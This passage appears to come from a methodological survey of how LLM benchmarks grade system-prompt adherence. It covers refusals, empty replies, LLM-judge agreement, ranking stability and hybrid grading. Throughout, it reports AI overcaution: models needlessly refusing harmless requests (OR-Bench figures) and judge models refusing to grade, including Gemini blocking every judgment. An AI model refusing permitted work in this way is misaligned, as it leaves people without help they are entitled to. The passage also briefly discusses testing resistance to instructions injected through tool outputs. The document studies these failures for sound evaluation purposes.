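At the benchmark's strictest level, a response passes only if it also includes a scripted refusal. Model A's 70 useful answers would all fail, so it would score 0%, while model B would score 90% if its refusals followed the script. Mean compliance fell from 93.2% to 85.0% at this level, but because of the extra condition, that doesn't necessarily mean models violated the original constraints more often. Every response that passed also obeyed the original constraint, so average compliance with that constraint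 was at least 85.0% and could have been higher than 93.2%. A useful answer without the scripted refusal still fails to follow the system prompt, but a developer would fix it differently from a violation of the original constraint.

McCauley and colleagues also checked whether models had resisted conflicting instructions in tool outputs just by refusing to do anything. Of 10,000 responses that had passed these tests, a judge rated 79.0% as fully completing the user's task, 16.8% as substantially completing it, 3.2% as materially incomplete and 0.95% as not attempting it. Blanket refusal therefore explains very few of these passes.

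That result may not apply to conflicts between a user and a system prompt. A model has little reason to refuse a user's legitimate request when the conflicting instruction comes from a tool, but refusing is a much more obvious choice when the user asks for something forbidden, as the results on forbidden topics show. The sample also pools only the passes from 32 model configurations, so most of it probably came from models that passed often. A weak model that passed mainly by refusing would barely affect the total.

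A model can also pass a tool test without resisting the conflicting instruction, if it stops before making the tool call that would show it the instruction. In the simulated agent tasks, models made that call in 98.3% of runs.

### Empty replies

An empty reply contains no banned word, so a program that only searches for "cheap" would pass it. The kettle shop's program avoids this by requiring at least one word. IH-Benchmark fails every empty reply, even if the model called tools first. Replies were empty in 1,145 of 430,080 runs (0.27%), mostly because the model produced malformed reasoning and no visible answer. These faults could be concentrated in a few models, and if they all came from one configuration, they would account for 8.5% of its 13,440 runs.

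Other benchmarks use different rules. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), which tests voice assistants that can use tools, has a judge decide whether a model refused to make a tool call. The judge must count an empty reply as a refusal, but not a message reporting a technical problem. A model that crashes and returns nothing is therefore recorded as refusing, and it earns credit if the test calls for a refusal.

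A third option is to give unusable output its own label. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of whether models behave differently when told they are being tested, has its judge choose among "refusal", "comply" and "unusable". Readers can then see how often a model produced nothing the judge could grade. For a developer, though, a blank reply is still a failure, so it should stay in the total number of tests.

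### Telling a refusal from an answer

To report refusals separately, researchers first have to identify them, often with a program that searches for stock phrases. In a study of demographic bias in chatbots, *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) flagged any response that contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or that was shorter than 50 characters. Of 67 responses flagged in one dataset, a manual check found that 63 were refusals. The same rule would do badly on the kettle shop's replies. It would flag response A, which gives the price and guarantee but adds "I can't speak for other shops", and "Aldo, £18.", which is short but answers a question about price.

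Small differences in typing can affect the count too. In the study's other dataset, the search at first found only 71 of the 91 refusals. In the 20 it missed, the model had written "can't" with a curved apostrophe, and the program searched only for a straight one.

One way to reduce such errors with little compute is to use code for obvious cases and an LLM judge for the rest. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) describes a system that labels "Sorry, I can't help with that" a refusal without calling the judge. When refusal wording comes with at least 200 characters of other content, the system passes the response to the judge.

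LLM judges identify clear refusals well. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), GPT-4o and a human annotator agreed on 96.9% of 1,540 responses, with a kappa of 0.93. Three judges in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) agreed almost perfectly on whether a model had refused to translate or summarize a text (Fleiss' kappa about 0.98). They agreed less on whether a model had added a warning when it did the task (0.75 to 0.80).

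Judges also disagree more about whether a hedged answer is harmful than about whether it is a refusal. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two judges label responses from 21 models as refusals, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The judges' estimates of how often each model refused harmless requests had a correlation of 0.99. Their estimates of how often each model complied harmfully had a correlation of only 0.36, and the disagreements were concentrated in responses with partial disclaimers or indirect help. A judge grading obedience to a system prompt faces a similar difficulty when an assistant says it can't discuss rivals and then hints that a rival's kettle leaks.

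Soft refusals, which decline without saying so, are harder to detect. An assistant might answer a different question, give only generalities or change the subject. Al Hasan and Biswas use LLM judges partly because they consider fixed rules inadequate for classifying such responses. Models can also announce a refusal and then do the task anyway. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore check in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* whether a response delivers what the user requested, regardless of how the model describes its response.

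Li and colleagues' judge, GPT-5.5, matched the human verdict on compliance in 95 of 100 cases. But this is weak evidence about implicit refusals, because the sample contained so few. Humans marked 77 responses as non-compliant, and the judge disagreed with them on whether the refusal was explicit or implicit in one case, with a kappa of 0.88. Those two figures are consistent with only four or five implicit refusals in the sample, so a judge could miss half of them and still appear accurate overall.

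*PowerBench* (2026), a test of how models treat requests that would shift power between people, instructs its judge to consider whether a response completes the request rather than its tone. Its judge and a second judge still disagreed on 151 of 2,880 responses, and in 133 of these only the benchmark's own judge labeled the response a refusal. If only the second judge labeled the other 18 as refusals, the choice of judge would change the measured refusal rate by four percentage points, even though the two agreed on about 95% of responses.

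Two judges can also make the same mistakes, which comparing them with each other won't reveal. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, the main judge and a second judge agreed with a kappa of at least 0.86 for every language. But when native speakers reviewed the main judge's labels, the kappa for Telugu was only 0.56. Four prompts caused 46 of the 68 disagreements in Telugu.

Definitions of refusal from safety research can also be a poor fit for system prompts. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of needless refusals, counts both direct and indirect refusals, and *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* counts a reply that offers a safe alternative as a refusal. Both rules suit tests of whether a model carried out a request, but when a request conflicts with a system prompt, the best response is often to offer a permitted alternative. If a customer asks for a comparison with the supermarket's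 kettle, the shop would want the assistant to decline and compare the shop's own models instead. Scoring this reply simply as a refusal would understate how useful the assistant was.

### Whether judges favor refusals

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that LLM judges rated ethical refusals, which cite possible harm, significantly more favorably than human users did. It found no such gap for technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as a lack of real-time data. Pasch calls the gap "moderation bias". The judges were probably responding to the moral reason, since a general preference for refusals would have affected both kinds.

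Nobody seems to have measured this bias in tests of system-prompt adherence. When the shop's assistant writes "I can only discuss our own products", it cites neither harm nor a technical limit, so Pasch's result doesn't show how a judge would treat it. A preference for refusals would matter little if the judge only has to decide whether a reply broke a ban, because a refusal passes anyway. It would distort scores more in control cases and ratings of task completion, where a needless refusal should fail.

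The shop could test for this bias by writing three refusals to a question its assistant should answer, such as which kettle suits a small kitchen. One could cite safety, one a missing stock list and one the shop's policy. The shop would then ask the judge, for each refusal, "Does the reply answer the customer's question?" If the judge sometimes passed the safety refusal but failed the other two, the moral reason would be influencing its verdict.

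Kashif and colleagues show how refusals can distort a score even if the judge doesn't favor them. They collected 720 responses about people from the United States and North Korea, some of whom had mental health conditions. All 154 confirmed refusals came from one model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the first of two datasets, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans.

The researchers then ran every refusal through seven tools for detecting bias, including four LLM judges. Two of the judges flagged most responses of any kind, so their verdicts were uninformative. The other two, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, flagged between 0% and 14% of the refusals, depending on the dataset. Without the refusals, the Llama judge flagged responses about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as responses about Americans in the first dataset. Including the refusals lowered that ratio to 2.03. For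 the Mistral judge, it fell from 4.96 to 3.78. The group that the model refused more often therefore appeared to receive fairer treatment.

Most of these verdicts are defensible, because a polite refusal usually contains no stereotype. But counting each one as evidence of fair treatment distorts the score. A judge that scores one response at a time can't detect that a model refuses one group more often than another, just as a judge that checks one reply against the shop's ban can't detect whether the assistant refuses nearly everyone. The judges in the study were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and all the refusals came from one model, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other tests. But even a better judge would need to compare responses to find the pattern.

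One non-LLM tool seemed to detect the unequal refusals, but only by accident. HurtLex, a dictionary of offensive terms, contains the entry "can". The program split "can't" into "can" and "t", so it flagged every refusal. Without that entry, the tool no longer seemed to detect the unequal refusals.

### Judges that decline to give a verdict

Sometimes the judge itself refuses. Bellibatlu and colleagues found this while testing how sensitive judges are to the wording of their prompts. One task asked judges which of two passages about COVID-19 was more relevant to a query. Given the same items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of the requests, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all of them.

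Of 1,000 requests to Sonnet, 583 produced a verdict, 249 a refusal and 168 an answer that the program couldn't read. Sonnet therefore failed to follow the required format in 22.4% of the 751 requests it attempted. Counting refusals as format errors would raise the failure rate to 41.7% of all requests. A clearer prompt might fix the format errors without reducing the refusals.

Dropping the items a judge refuses to grade is risky because they are rarely a random sample. A judge is most likely to refuse sensitive material, and tests of system prompts can include abusive messages or attempts to extract secrets. If models break their instructions more often on those tests, dropping them raises every model's score. It can also change the ranking if the judge refuses to grade one model's replies more often than another's.

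Researchers can report how much the missing verdicts could matter. If a judge passes $P$ responses, fails $F$ and declines $M$, its pass rate with a complete set of verdicts would lie between

$$\frac{P}{P+F+M} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{P+M}{P+F+M}.$$

Suppose the shop's judge passes 72 replies, fails 18 and declines to grade 10. Dropping the missing verdicts gives a score of 80%, but the score for all 100 replies could be anywhere from 72% to 82%. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated similar bounds for how often Sonnet's verdicts stayed the same when they reworded the question. Refusals left 130 of the 500 pairs of requests without a usable comparison, so the agreement rate could be anywhere from 48.6% to 74.6%.

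In extreme cases, a judge may return no verdicts. Feldmann and Gosain (2026) tried Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge in a study of how chatbots moderate sensitive content. It blocked every attempt on safety grounds, although the task was only to decide which responses were more heavily moderated. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed all the judgments. Missing verdicts were much rarer in IH-Benchmark, where only ten of about 176,000 runs in tests that use a judge were lost to failed judge calls. This may be because most of its tests use requests that would be harmless without the system prompt.

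A team can send responses that lack a verdict to a second judge or a human rater. It should still report how many verdicts were missing, because the replacement may be stricter or more lenient than the original judge.

### Measuring usefulness as well as obedience

Control cases expose models that refuse everything, but not models that refuse only under conflict. If model B answered every control question well, it would score 100% on the controls and 90% on the conflict cases without ever giving a useful answer under conflict. IH-Benchmark reports control and conflict scores separately, so readers can spot a model that refuses everything. Detecting a model that refuses only under conflict requires checking whether its answers in the conflict cases are useful.

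The simplest way is to publish separate counts of useful answers, refusals and violations instead of one score. In the opening example, model A would have 70, 0 and 30, and model B would have 0, 90 and 10. Readers can calculate either score from these counts. Kashif and colleagues recommend a further category for replies that open with a disclaimer and then answer. A system-prompt benchmark could also separate refusals that the developer scripted from refusals of permitted requests.

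A high refusal rate doesn't guarantee few violations. Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, the rates of refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones had almost no correlation (−0.03). On *OR-Bench*, Airavata 7B refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while the rates for Qwen 2.5 7B were 0.8% and 0.16%. With only 21 models, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible, and these tests measured safety, not obedience to system prompts. But the examples show why researchers need to measure both kinds of failure.

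Tests can also target needless refusals directly. Guo and colleagues' *IH-Challenge* includes tasks in which a harmless request looks like a forbidden one, and refusing counts as a failure. In one example, the higher-priority message gives the model a password and says the password isn't confidential. A model that refuses whenever it sees a password fails this task, though it would do well on tests of keeping secrets. Code can grade such tasks by checking for content that a useful answer must contain.

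After training on *IH-Challenge*, GPT-5 Mini's score on its tests for needless refusals rose from 0.79 to 1.00. Some of that gain was to be expected because the training included similar tasks. TensorTrust, an existing benchmark of attacks on a model's instructions, provides a better check. Guo and colleagues changed some of its tasks so that the higher-priority message allowed what the user wanted. The model scored 0.91 on these before training and 0.90 after. Its resistance to attacks on the system message rose from 0.86 to 0.94, so it hadn't improved simply by refusing more requests of that kind.

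A model that refused everything would get full marks on the tasks that test keeping secrets and none on the tasks that penalize refusal, so it would score 50% if a benchmark weighted the two groups equally. The kettle shop could write its own tasks that penalize refusal, such as "Which kettle costs the least?" and "Is the Cheapside branch open on Sunday?" Both questions seem related to the ban on "cheap", but the assistant can answer them without breaking it.

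## How the choice of grader changes scores and rankings

A benchmark's rules for refusals and empty replies determine what should count as a pass. The scores then depend on how often the grader judges replies correctly, and the rankings can also change if it makes different mistakes with different models.

### When grading errors reverse the order

Suppose the kettle shop is choosing between two models for its assistant. Model A obeys the shop's rules in 80% of its replies and model B in 76%, but the shop sees only the grader's verdicts. Let $s$ be a model's true pass rate, $g$ the chance that the grader passes a compliant reply, and $h$ the chance that it passes a violation. The measured pass rate is

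$$m = s\,g + (1-s)\,h.$$

If the grader passes 95% of compliant replies ($g$) and 40% of violations ($h$), model A scores 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40, or 84.0%, and model B scores 81.8%. Both scores are too high, and the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.2, but A is still ahead. As long as $g$ and $h$ are the same for both models, the measured gap is the true gap times $g-h$, which is Youden's J again. A grader that passes compliant replies more often than violations therefore keeps the models in the right order.

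But a grader may not treat two models alike, because a reply's length, tone or author can sway it. Model B might break the topic rule by hinting at the supermarket's kettle, while model A recommends it outright. If the grader passes 60% of B's violations, B overtakes A.

| What the grader passes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of compliant replies and 40% of violations, for both models | 84.0% | 81.8% |
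| The same, except 60% of B's violations | 84.0% | 86.6% |
| The same as the first row, except 98% of B's compliant replies | 84.0% | 84.1% |

In the last row, the grader is only three points kinder to B's compliant replies, and B still edges ahead. With subscripts for the two models, the measured gap is

$$m_A-m_B=(g_A-h_A)(s_A-s_B)-s_B(g_B-g_A)-(1-s_B)(h_B-h_A).$$

Because 76% of B's replies comply, extra leniency toward B's compliant replies has a weight of 0.76, compared with 0.24 for extra leniency toward its violations. To produce a tie, the grader would have to pass B's compliant replies at a rate 2.9 percentage points higher than A's, or B's violations at a rate 9.2 points higher than A's.

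This imbalance grows as models improve. If the true compliance rates were 98% and 97%, a 0.6-point difference between the two models' false-fail rates would erase the gap, whereas their false-pass rates would have to differ by 18 points. A team comparing two strong models should therefore worry more about uneven false fails than about uneven false passes.

### How errors build up over a checklist

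Many benchmarks also report how often a reply satisfies every constraint, and grading errors affect that figure much more than they affect scores on single constraints. Suppose each reply has ten constraints and a judge grades each one correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, a model that never broke a rule would score only about 60% ($0.95^{10}$). A judge that was right 99% of the time would give the same model about 90%, so a difference of 4 points in the judges' accuracy on single constraints becomes a difference of about 30 points in the model's score.

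False passes become rarer over a long checklist, because a reply with a violation has to pass every other check too. Suppose the judge passes 95% of satisfied constraints and 40% of violated ones. A reply that breaks one rule out of ten passes all ten checks about 25% of the time ($0.40 \times 0.95^9$). The judge passes satisfied constraints 55 points more often than violated ones, but it passes fully compliant replies only 35 points more often than those with one violation, so whole-reply scores separate good models from bad ones less well.

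For example, suppose one model satisfies 98% of constraints and another 94%, and violations are independent. The first model would obey all ten constraints in 82% of replies and the second in 54%, but this judge would give them scores of 53% and 42%. It would rank the models correctly but shrink the gap between them from 28 points to 11.

These figures assume independent errors, and errors that cluster in a few replies would have a smaller effect. Violations also cluster, so even with the same grader, a ranking can depend on whether the score counts individual checks or conversations without any violation. Huang and colleagues tested models on conversations of two to five turns, checking each reply against a code of conduct. GPT-4o violated 37.5% of the checks, fewer than Claude Opus 5.5's 42.6%, but it broke at least one rule in 76.0% of the conversations, compared with 68.6% for Claude.

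### Three judges and one set of replies

Researchers can easily test how much a score depends on the judge by having different judges grade the same stored replies. Pan and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B as judges. Each graded replies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to *CFBench*, a benchmark of ordinary instructions that each contain several constraints.

When each judge received the whole checklist and returned only verdicts, the share of constraints judged satisfied ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 as the judge to 80% with GPT-4o. Those two judges must have disagreed on at least about a quarter of the constraints. When the judges graded one item per call and wrote out their reasoning first, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%.

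The narrower range probably reflects better grading, because the same two changes made judges more accurate on the disputed items in *RUBRICEVAL*. The narrowing alone wouldn't prove this, since judges can converge on a wrong answer. Even with the most expensive set-up, the choice of judge alone still made a difference of 12 points.

The comparison covers only one model, so it shows a shift in scores but can't show a change in rank. If GPT-4o inflated every model's score equally, a leaderboard graded by GPT-4o would still rank the models correctly. Comparing scores across papers can mislead readers when the graders differ. Suppose one paper used GPT-4o and reported 80% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and another used GPT-5.1 and reported 70% for a different model. A reader would naturally conclude that Qwen was better, although GPT-5.1 gave Qwen only 55%.

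### Do rankings survive a change of judge?

Testing whether rankings change too requires regrading many models. Huang and colleagues did this for 26 models, plus three extra versions of Claude Opus 4.6 with different limits on its reasoning. They gave the same replies and judge prompts to their usual judge, Claude Opus 4.6, and to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the three on 89,866 verdicts. As in the team's human studies, the models being graded had no system prompt.

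The table gives the violation rates of eight of the models, so lower is better.

| Model | Judge: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 16.2% | 13.6% | 18.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 19.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.9% | 27.6% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29.3% | 28.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 38.4% | 37.8% | 46.8% |
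| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 40.2% | 44.3% |
| Grok 3 | 62.5% | 67.9% | 70.6% |

The scores depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4 was stricter than Claude on all 29 entries, by 2.1 to 12.8 points. Gemini was more lenient than Claude on 24 of them, by up to 10.8 points. Pairs of judges agreed on only 74% to 86% of individual verdicts.

The rankings were much steadier. All three judges put Grok 4.7 first, GPT-6 Astra second and Grok 3 last. Huang and colleagues measured the similarity of the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of entry $i$, and there are $n$ entries without ties, it is

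$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

For the three pairs of judges, the correlations between rankings were 0.961, 0.967 and 0.975, where 1 means the rankings are identical. Rankings can be this similar even when a fifth of the verdicts differ, because much of the disagreement comes from one judge being stricter with every model.

Even with a correlation of 0.967, a typical entry among the 29 moves about two places when the judge changes. The correlation is this high partly because the models differ so much. Under every judge, a wide gap separates the same 14 entries, which have the lowest violation rates, from the other 15. Within each group, the correlations between judges fall to between 0.83 and 0.93.

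The 26 models form 325 pairs. Based on the published rates, at least two judges disagreed about the order of 29 of them. Claude's verdicts put the two models within three points of each other in 49 pairs, and the judges disagreed about 25 of these. They disagreed about only 4 of the other 276. A lead of three points or less on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that another judge would rank the same model higher, while a lead of ten points is very strong evidence.

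Gemini 3.8 Flash did 7.1 points better than GPT-4o with Claude as the judge but 0.6 points worse with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and this was the largest lead to disappear. Switching from Claude to GPT-5.4 raised the measured violation rate by 11.8 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4.1 points for GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 being equally stricter with both models can't explain this difference, so the two judges must have disagreed more about one model's replies than about the other's, as in the kettle shop's second row. GPT-4o also overtook Grok 4.3 when either of the other judges replaced Claude.

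Judges might also favor models from their own company, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 0.9 points with Claude as the judge, by 6.5 with GPT-5.4, and by 3.4 with Gemini, which comes from neither company. We would expect this pattern if Claude and GPT-5.4 each slightly favored their own company's model. But Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by less when it judged itself (3.9 points) than when Gemini was the judge (5.4), the opposite of what that bias would produce.

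Across all the entries, the difference in strictness between Claude and GPT-5.4 as judges was 5.6 points larger for Anthropic's models than for the rest. Huang and colleagues attribute part of this to how the judges treat models with few violations from any company. After accounting for that, about four points remain for the Claude Opus models. Either Claude was too lenient with them or GPT-5.4 was too harsh, and comparing two judges can't show which.

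### Why a poor judge can produce a good ranking

GPT-5.4 agreed with people less than the other judges did. In the team's second human study, it matched the annotators in 71.7% of comparisons, compared with 79.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 82.2% for Claude. Even so, its leaderboard was the closest to Claude's.

In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Thakur and colleagues reported a more extreme case from a trivia experiment. They compared 13 graders' rankings of nine models with a ranking based on human verdicts. One grader, a program that passed any answer containing the reference answer, often disagreed with people about individual answers, as did Mistral 7B, a small language model. But their rankings correlated with the human ranking at 0.99 and 0.98, about as well as GPT-4 Turbo's.

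A program that fails correct answers because of unusual phrasing will give scores that are too low, but it will still rank the models correctly if they all phrase their answers unusually about as often. Most of the 13 graders in the paper had rank correlations above 0.7, and they had more trouble ordering the weaker models than the stronger ones.

This result is encouraging but easy to overstate. The nine models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, so many of the differences between them were large. The correlation is also a coarse measure with only nine models, since swapping one pair of neighbors lowers it from 1 to 0.98. Trivia questions have short answers that a program can look up, but a system prompt can contain rules about topic and persona, which one model may break openly and another through hints.

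Even a fairly simple grader can put one system at a disadvantage. In *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared six systems that let AI agents store and retrieve information from long conversations. They graded the answers with an F1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and with GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge. On F1, SimpleMem scored 0.268 and AMem only 0.116. With the judge, AMem scored between 0.48 and 0.51, while SimpleMem stayed below 0.30. AMem tends to rephrase what it has stored, so counting shared words penalized it more than SimpleMem.

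Jiang and colleagues also changed the judge's prompt while keeping the judge. They took three prompts from the developers of three of the systems. The bottom four systems kept their places, but the top two swapped:

| Source of the judge's prompt | MAGMA's score | Nemori's score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGMA | 0.670 | 0.602 |
| Nemori | 0.741 | 0.781 |
| SimpleMem | 0.665 | 0.649 |

MAGMA and Nemori each ranked first under the prompt from their own developers. This may be a coincidence, and SimpleMem ranked only fifth under its own prompt. But a developer who writes both a system and its grading prompt may apply the same idea of a good answer to both. Jiang and colleagues, some of whom also developed MAGMA, conclude that the rankings are robust across prompts. That is fair for the six systems as a whole, but which one ranks first depends on the prompt.

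A similar problem affects any benchmark that changes its judge but keeps the judge's prompts. Huang and colleagues revised their prompts until Claude's verdicts matched their own interpretation of each rule. They then gave the same prompts to GPT-5.4 and Gemini without tuning them for either model. On the rule against hooks that keep the user talking longer than necessary, GPT-5.4 found violations in 79.3% of the replies checked, and Claude in 49.3%. In the comparison with human labels, GPT-5.4 agreed with people on this rule only 57.5% of the time, while people agreed with each other 95% of the time. A prompt written for GPT-5.4 might remove some of that difference.

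Rankings on one rule are therefore less reliable than overall rankings, where errors on different rules can partly cancel out. Conclusions about progress on one rule are also less reliable. When Claude or Gemini was the grader, new releases had improved least on the rule that models must admit to being an AI, but GPT-5.4's verdicts didn't support that finding. If the kettle shop cares mostly about its topic rule, it can't assume that the ranking on that rule is stable just because the overall ranking is.

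### One benchmark name, several measurements

A benchmark's name usually refers to its test cases, and teams can grade responses to the same cases differently. For *IH-Benchmark*, which tests system prompts directly, McCauley and colleagues validated GPT 5.6 Terra as the judge on 300 human-labeled responses. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues used the same benchmark to measure the effect of a training method, but with GPT-5 mini as the judge.

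They describe GPT-5 mini as the benchmark's configured judge, so it may have come with the version of the software they used. GPT 5.6 Terra got the perfect result on the 300 responses, so that result can't show how often GPT-5 mini is right, even if the two judges receive the same instructions.

Changing the judge would not affect the 1,585 of 2,688 scenarios that code alone grades. In the rest, the verdicts most likely to change are those on replies close to the line between pass and fail. In the forbidden-topic tests, GPT 5.6 Terra put about 22% of replies in the two middle categories, on either side of that line. If another judge failed a quarter of the replies that only just passed, the failure rate would rise from 9% to about 13%. In the tests for disparaging the client's brand, only about 2% of replies were in those categories, so a new judge would have to disagree about much clearer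 cases to change the result.

The two papers also calculate different quantities. McCauley and colleagues report the share of conflict cases that a model passes, weighting each kind of rule equally. Chen and colleagues divide the pass rate on conflict cases by the pass rate on control cases. If a model passes 72% of conflict cases and 90% of controls, it scores 72% by the first method (if results are similar across kinds of rule) and 80% by the second. Putting both numbers on one leaderboard would be a mistake, even if the same judge had produced them.

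McCauley and colleagues have changed the benchmark as well. An earlier version had 2,336 scenarios, and a model's overall score was the share of all scenarios it passed, including the controls. In its tests of conflicts between a user and a system prompt, 275 of the 734 scenarios were controls. A model that passed 70% of the conflict cases and 97% of the controls would have scored 80% on those tests. The current version leaves controls out of the main score, so the same behavior would score about 70%. A reader who compared the two figures might think the model had become worse at obeying its system prompt.

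Chen and colleagues used the same judge and formula to test each model before and after training, so none of this undermines the comparisons within their paper. A judge that was consistently too strict or too lenient would not create a false improvement. Training could still change the style of a model's replies and with it the judge's error rates, and the before-and-after comparison would then have the same problem as a comparison between two models.

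Published margins of error usually leave out the choice of judge. McCauley and colleagues ran every scenario five times per model, and the overall scores had a standard deviation of at most 2.5 points. Among the leading models, it was 0.1 points for GPT 5.4, which scored 97.8%, and 0.2 for Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 97.2%. These figures only measure how much scores vary when the same judge grades new runs. Switching to another judge could reverse the order if, in the scenarios that use a judge, the new one wrongly failed compliant replies one or two percentage points more often for GPT 5.4 than for Claude.

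A small scoring rule can also affect one model much more than the others. Huang and colleagues count a reply as free of violations if it continues the user's message instead of answering it. This rule applied to 3.5% of GPT-6 Astra's checks and to less than 1% of any other model's. Counting those replies as violations would raise Astra's violation rate from 19.2% to 22.7%. Astra would still rank second, because the next model's rate was 27.2%, but the rule could have changed the ranking if the two rates had been closer.

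To make scores comparable, a paper would have to name the version of the test cases, the judge model, the judge's prompt and the formula. Chen and colleagues give the exact revision of each benchmark they used, which lets others repeat the test. A team that changes judges can regrade the old models' stored replies, as Huang and colleagues did, so that the same judge grades every model on the leaderboard. If nobody kept the replies, the old models have to answer again, which isn't always possible. Huang and colleagues had to use Gemini 2.5 Flash to continue some conversations that Gemini 2.0 Flash had started, because Google no longer offered the older model.

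## Combining code, LLM judges and human labels

A benchmark can use code for rules a program can check, LLM judges for rules about meaning, and people for replies the judges disagree on. Human labels also show how often the judges are wrong, so they can be used to correct the final score.

### Choosing a grader for each constraint

The kettle shop could divide its four rules like this:

| Constraint | First grader | When a person decides |
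|---|---|---|
| Never write "cheap" | Code searches for the word | The assistant only quotes the word, if the shop wants to allow that |
| Under 80 words | Code counts the words | Never |
| Only the shop's products | Two LLM judges | The judges disagree |
| Courteous | Two LLM judges | The judges disagree, or the reply is in a large random sample |

Shergadwala also recommends using code to check countable rules, since LLM judges miscount. The courtesy rule needs more human checking than the topic rule because LLM judges can disagree with people about manner even when the people agree with each other. Huang and colleagues found this with flattery.

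This saves a lot of human work. A thousand replies need 4,000 verdicts, and code produces half of them with almost no effort. If the two judges disagree on 8% of the other 2,000, people have to settle only 160.

The shop could also make fewer judge calls by running the code checks first. Response B contains "cheap", so it fails as a whole regardless of the judges' verdicts. McCauley and colleagues skip the judge in such cases. But the shop would then not record that response B also discussed a rival's kettle, so a benchmark that reports a score for each constraint should run every check.

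### What a hybrid gains over a judge alone

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) measured the gain from combining code with an LLM judge in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*. Their benchmark, *ComplexBench*, has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 yes-or-no questions. When a rule can settle a question, a language model extracts the relevant part of the response and code checks it, as in *AGENTIF*. GPT-4 answers the remaining questions directly.

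The researchers compared both methods with human verdicts on responses to 200 of the instructions:

| Questions | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with code |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable by rule (17%) | 82.0% | 95.4% |
| Open-ended (83%) | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| All | 85.6% | 87.8% |

Code removed about three quarters of the disagreements on checkable questions, but the overall gain was only 2.3 points because so few questions were checkable. In a system prompt like the shop's, where half the rules are checkable, the same improvement would add nearly seven points.

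*ComplexBench* also accounts for dependencies between questions. If an instruction says to do one thing for paintings with animals and another for paintings without, a response that chooses the wrong branch fails every question about the right one. This raised the benchmark's agreement with people when comparing two responses from 57.4% to 61.4%. But it also spreads grading errors. If the judge wrongly fails a question that three others depend on, the response loses all four.

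*VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain. The paper measures how often each grader identified which of two responses followed an instruction better. Code checked length, keywords and format, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judged style and content.

| Grader | Countable rules | Rules about meaning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B alone | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
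| Both | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the researchers probably counted a grader as wrong when it gave both responses the same verdict. The low percentages therefore don't mean QwQ usually preferred the worse response. The hybrid gained more here than in *ComplexBench* because most pairs depended on countable rules, and QwQ was especially poor at checking keywords and length.

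Peng and colleagues then used the hybrid to reward models during training. Models trained with only one of the two graders did notably worse.

### RubricEval's procedure for disputes

Code can't settle a dispute about whether a reply stays on topic, and people are expensive. Pan and colleagues therefore developed a way for models to settle most of the disputes in *RUBRICEVAL*. They first tried several methods on 506 human-labeled items:

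| Method | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Four judges, when all agree | 96.6% | 0.93 |
| Majority vote, when they don't | 69.5% | 0.39 |
| Best single judge (o3), on the same disputed items | 79.9% | 0.60 |
| Two meta-judges, on disputed items | 85.4% | 0.69 |

A meta-judge is a model that reads the other judges' arguments before giving its own verdict. On disputed items, one strong judge beat the majority vote by ten points. The vote is uninformative on these items because four judges who disagree can only split three to one or two to two.

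The final procedure produced the benchmark's easy and hard sets. The four judges (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) graded whole checklists and then regraded the disputed items one at a time, which settled the 2,034 easy items. The meta-judges, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, settled the 1,452 hard ones, and Pan and colleagues discarded any item on which the two disagreed.

They also dropped every item that got a unanimous verdict in the first round, because they wanted a difficult test for judges. A benchmark that scores chatbots would keep those verdicts and use later rounds only for the remaining items.

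The meta-judges' 85.4% may overstate their advantage over o3 alone. The method accepts a verdict only when both meta-judges agree, so the figure probably excludes the items they disagreed on, which were likely the hardest.

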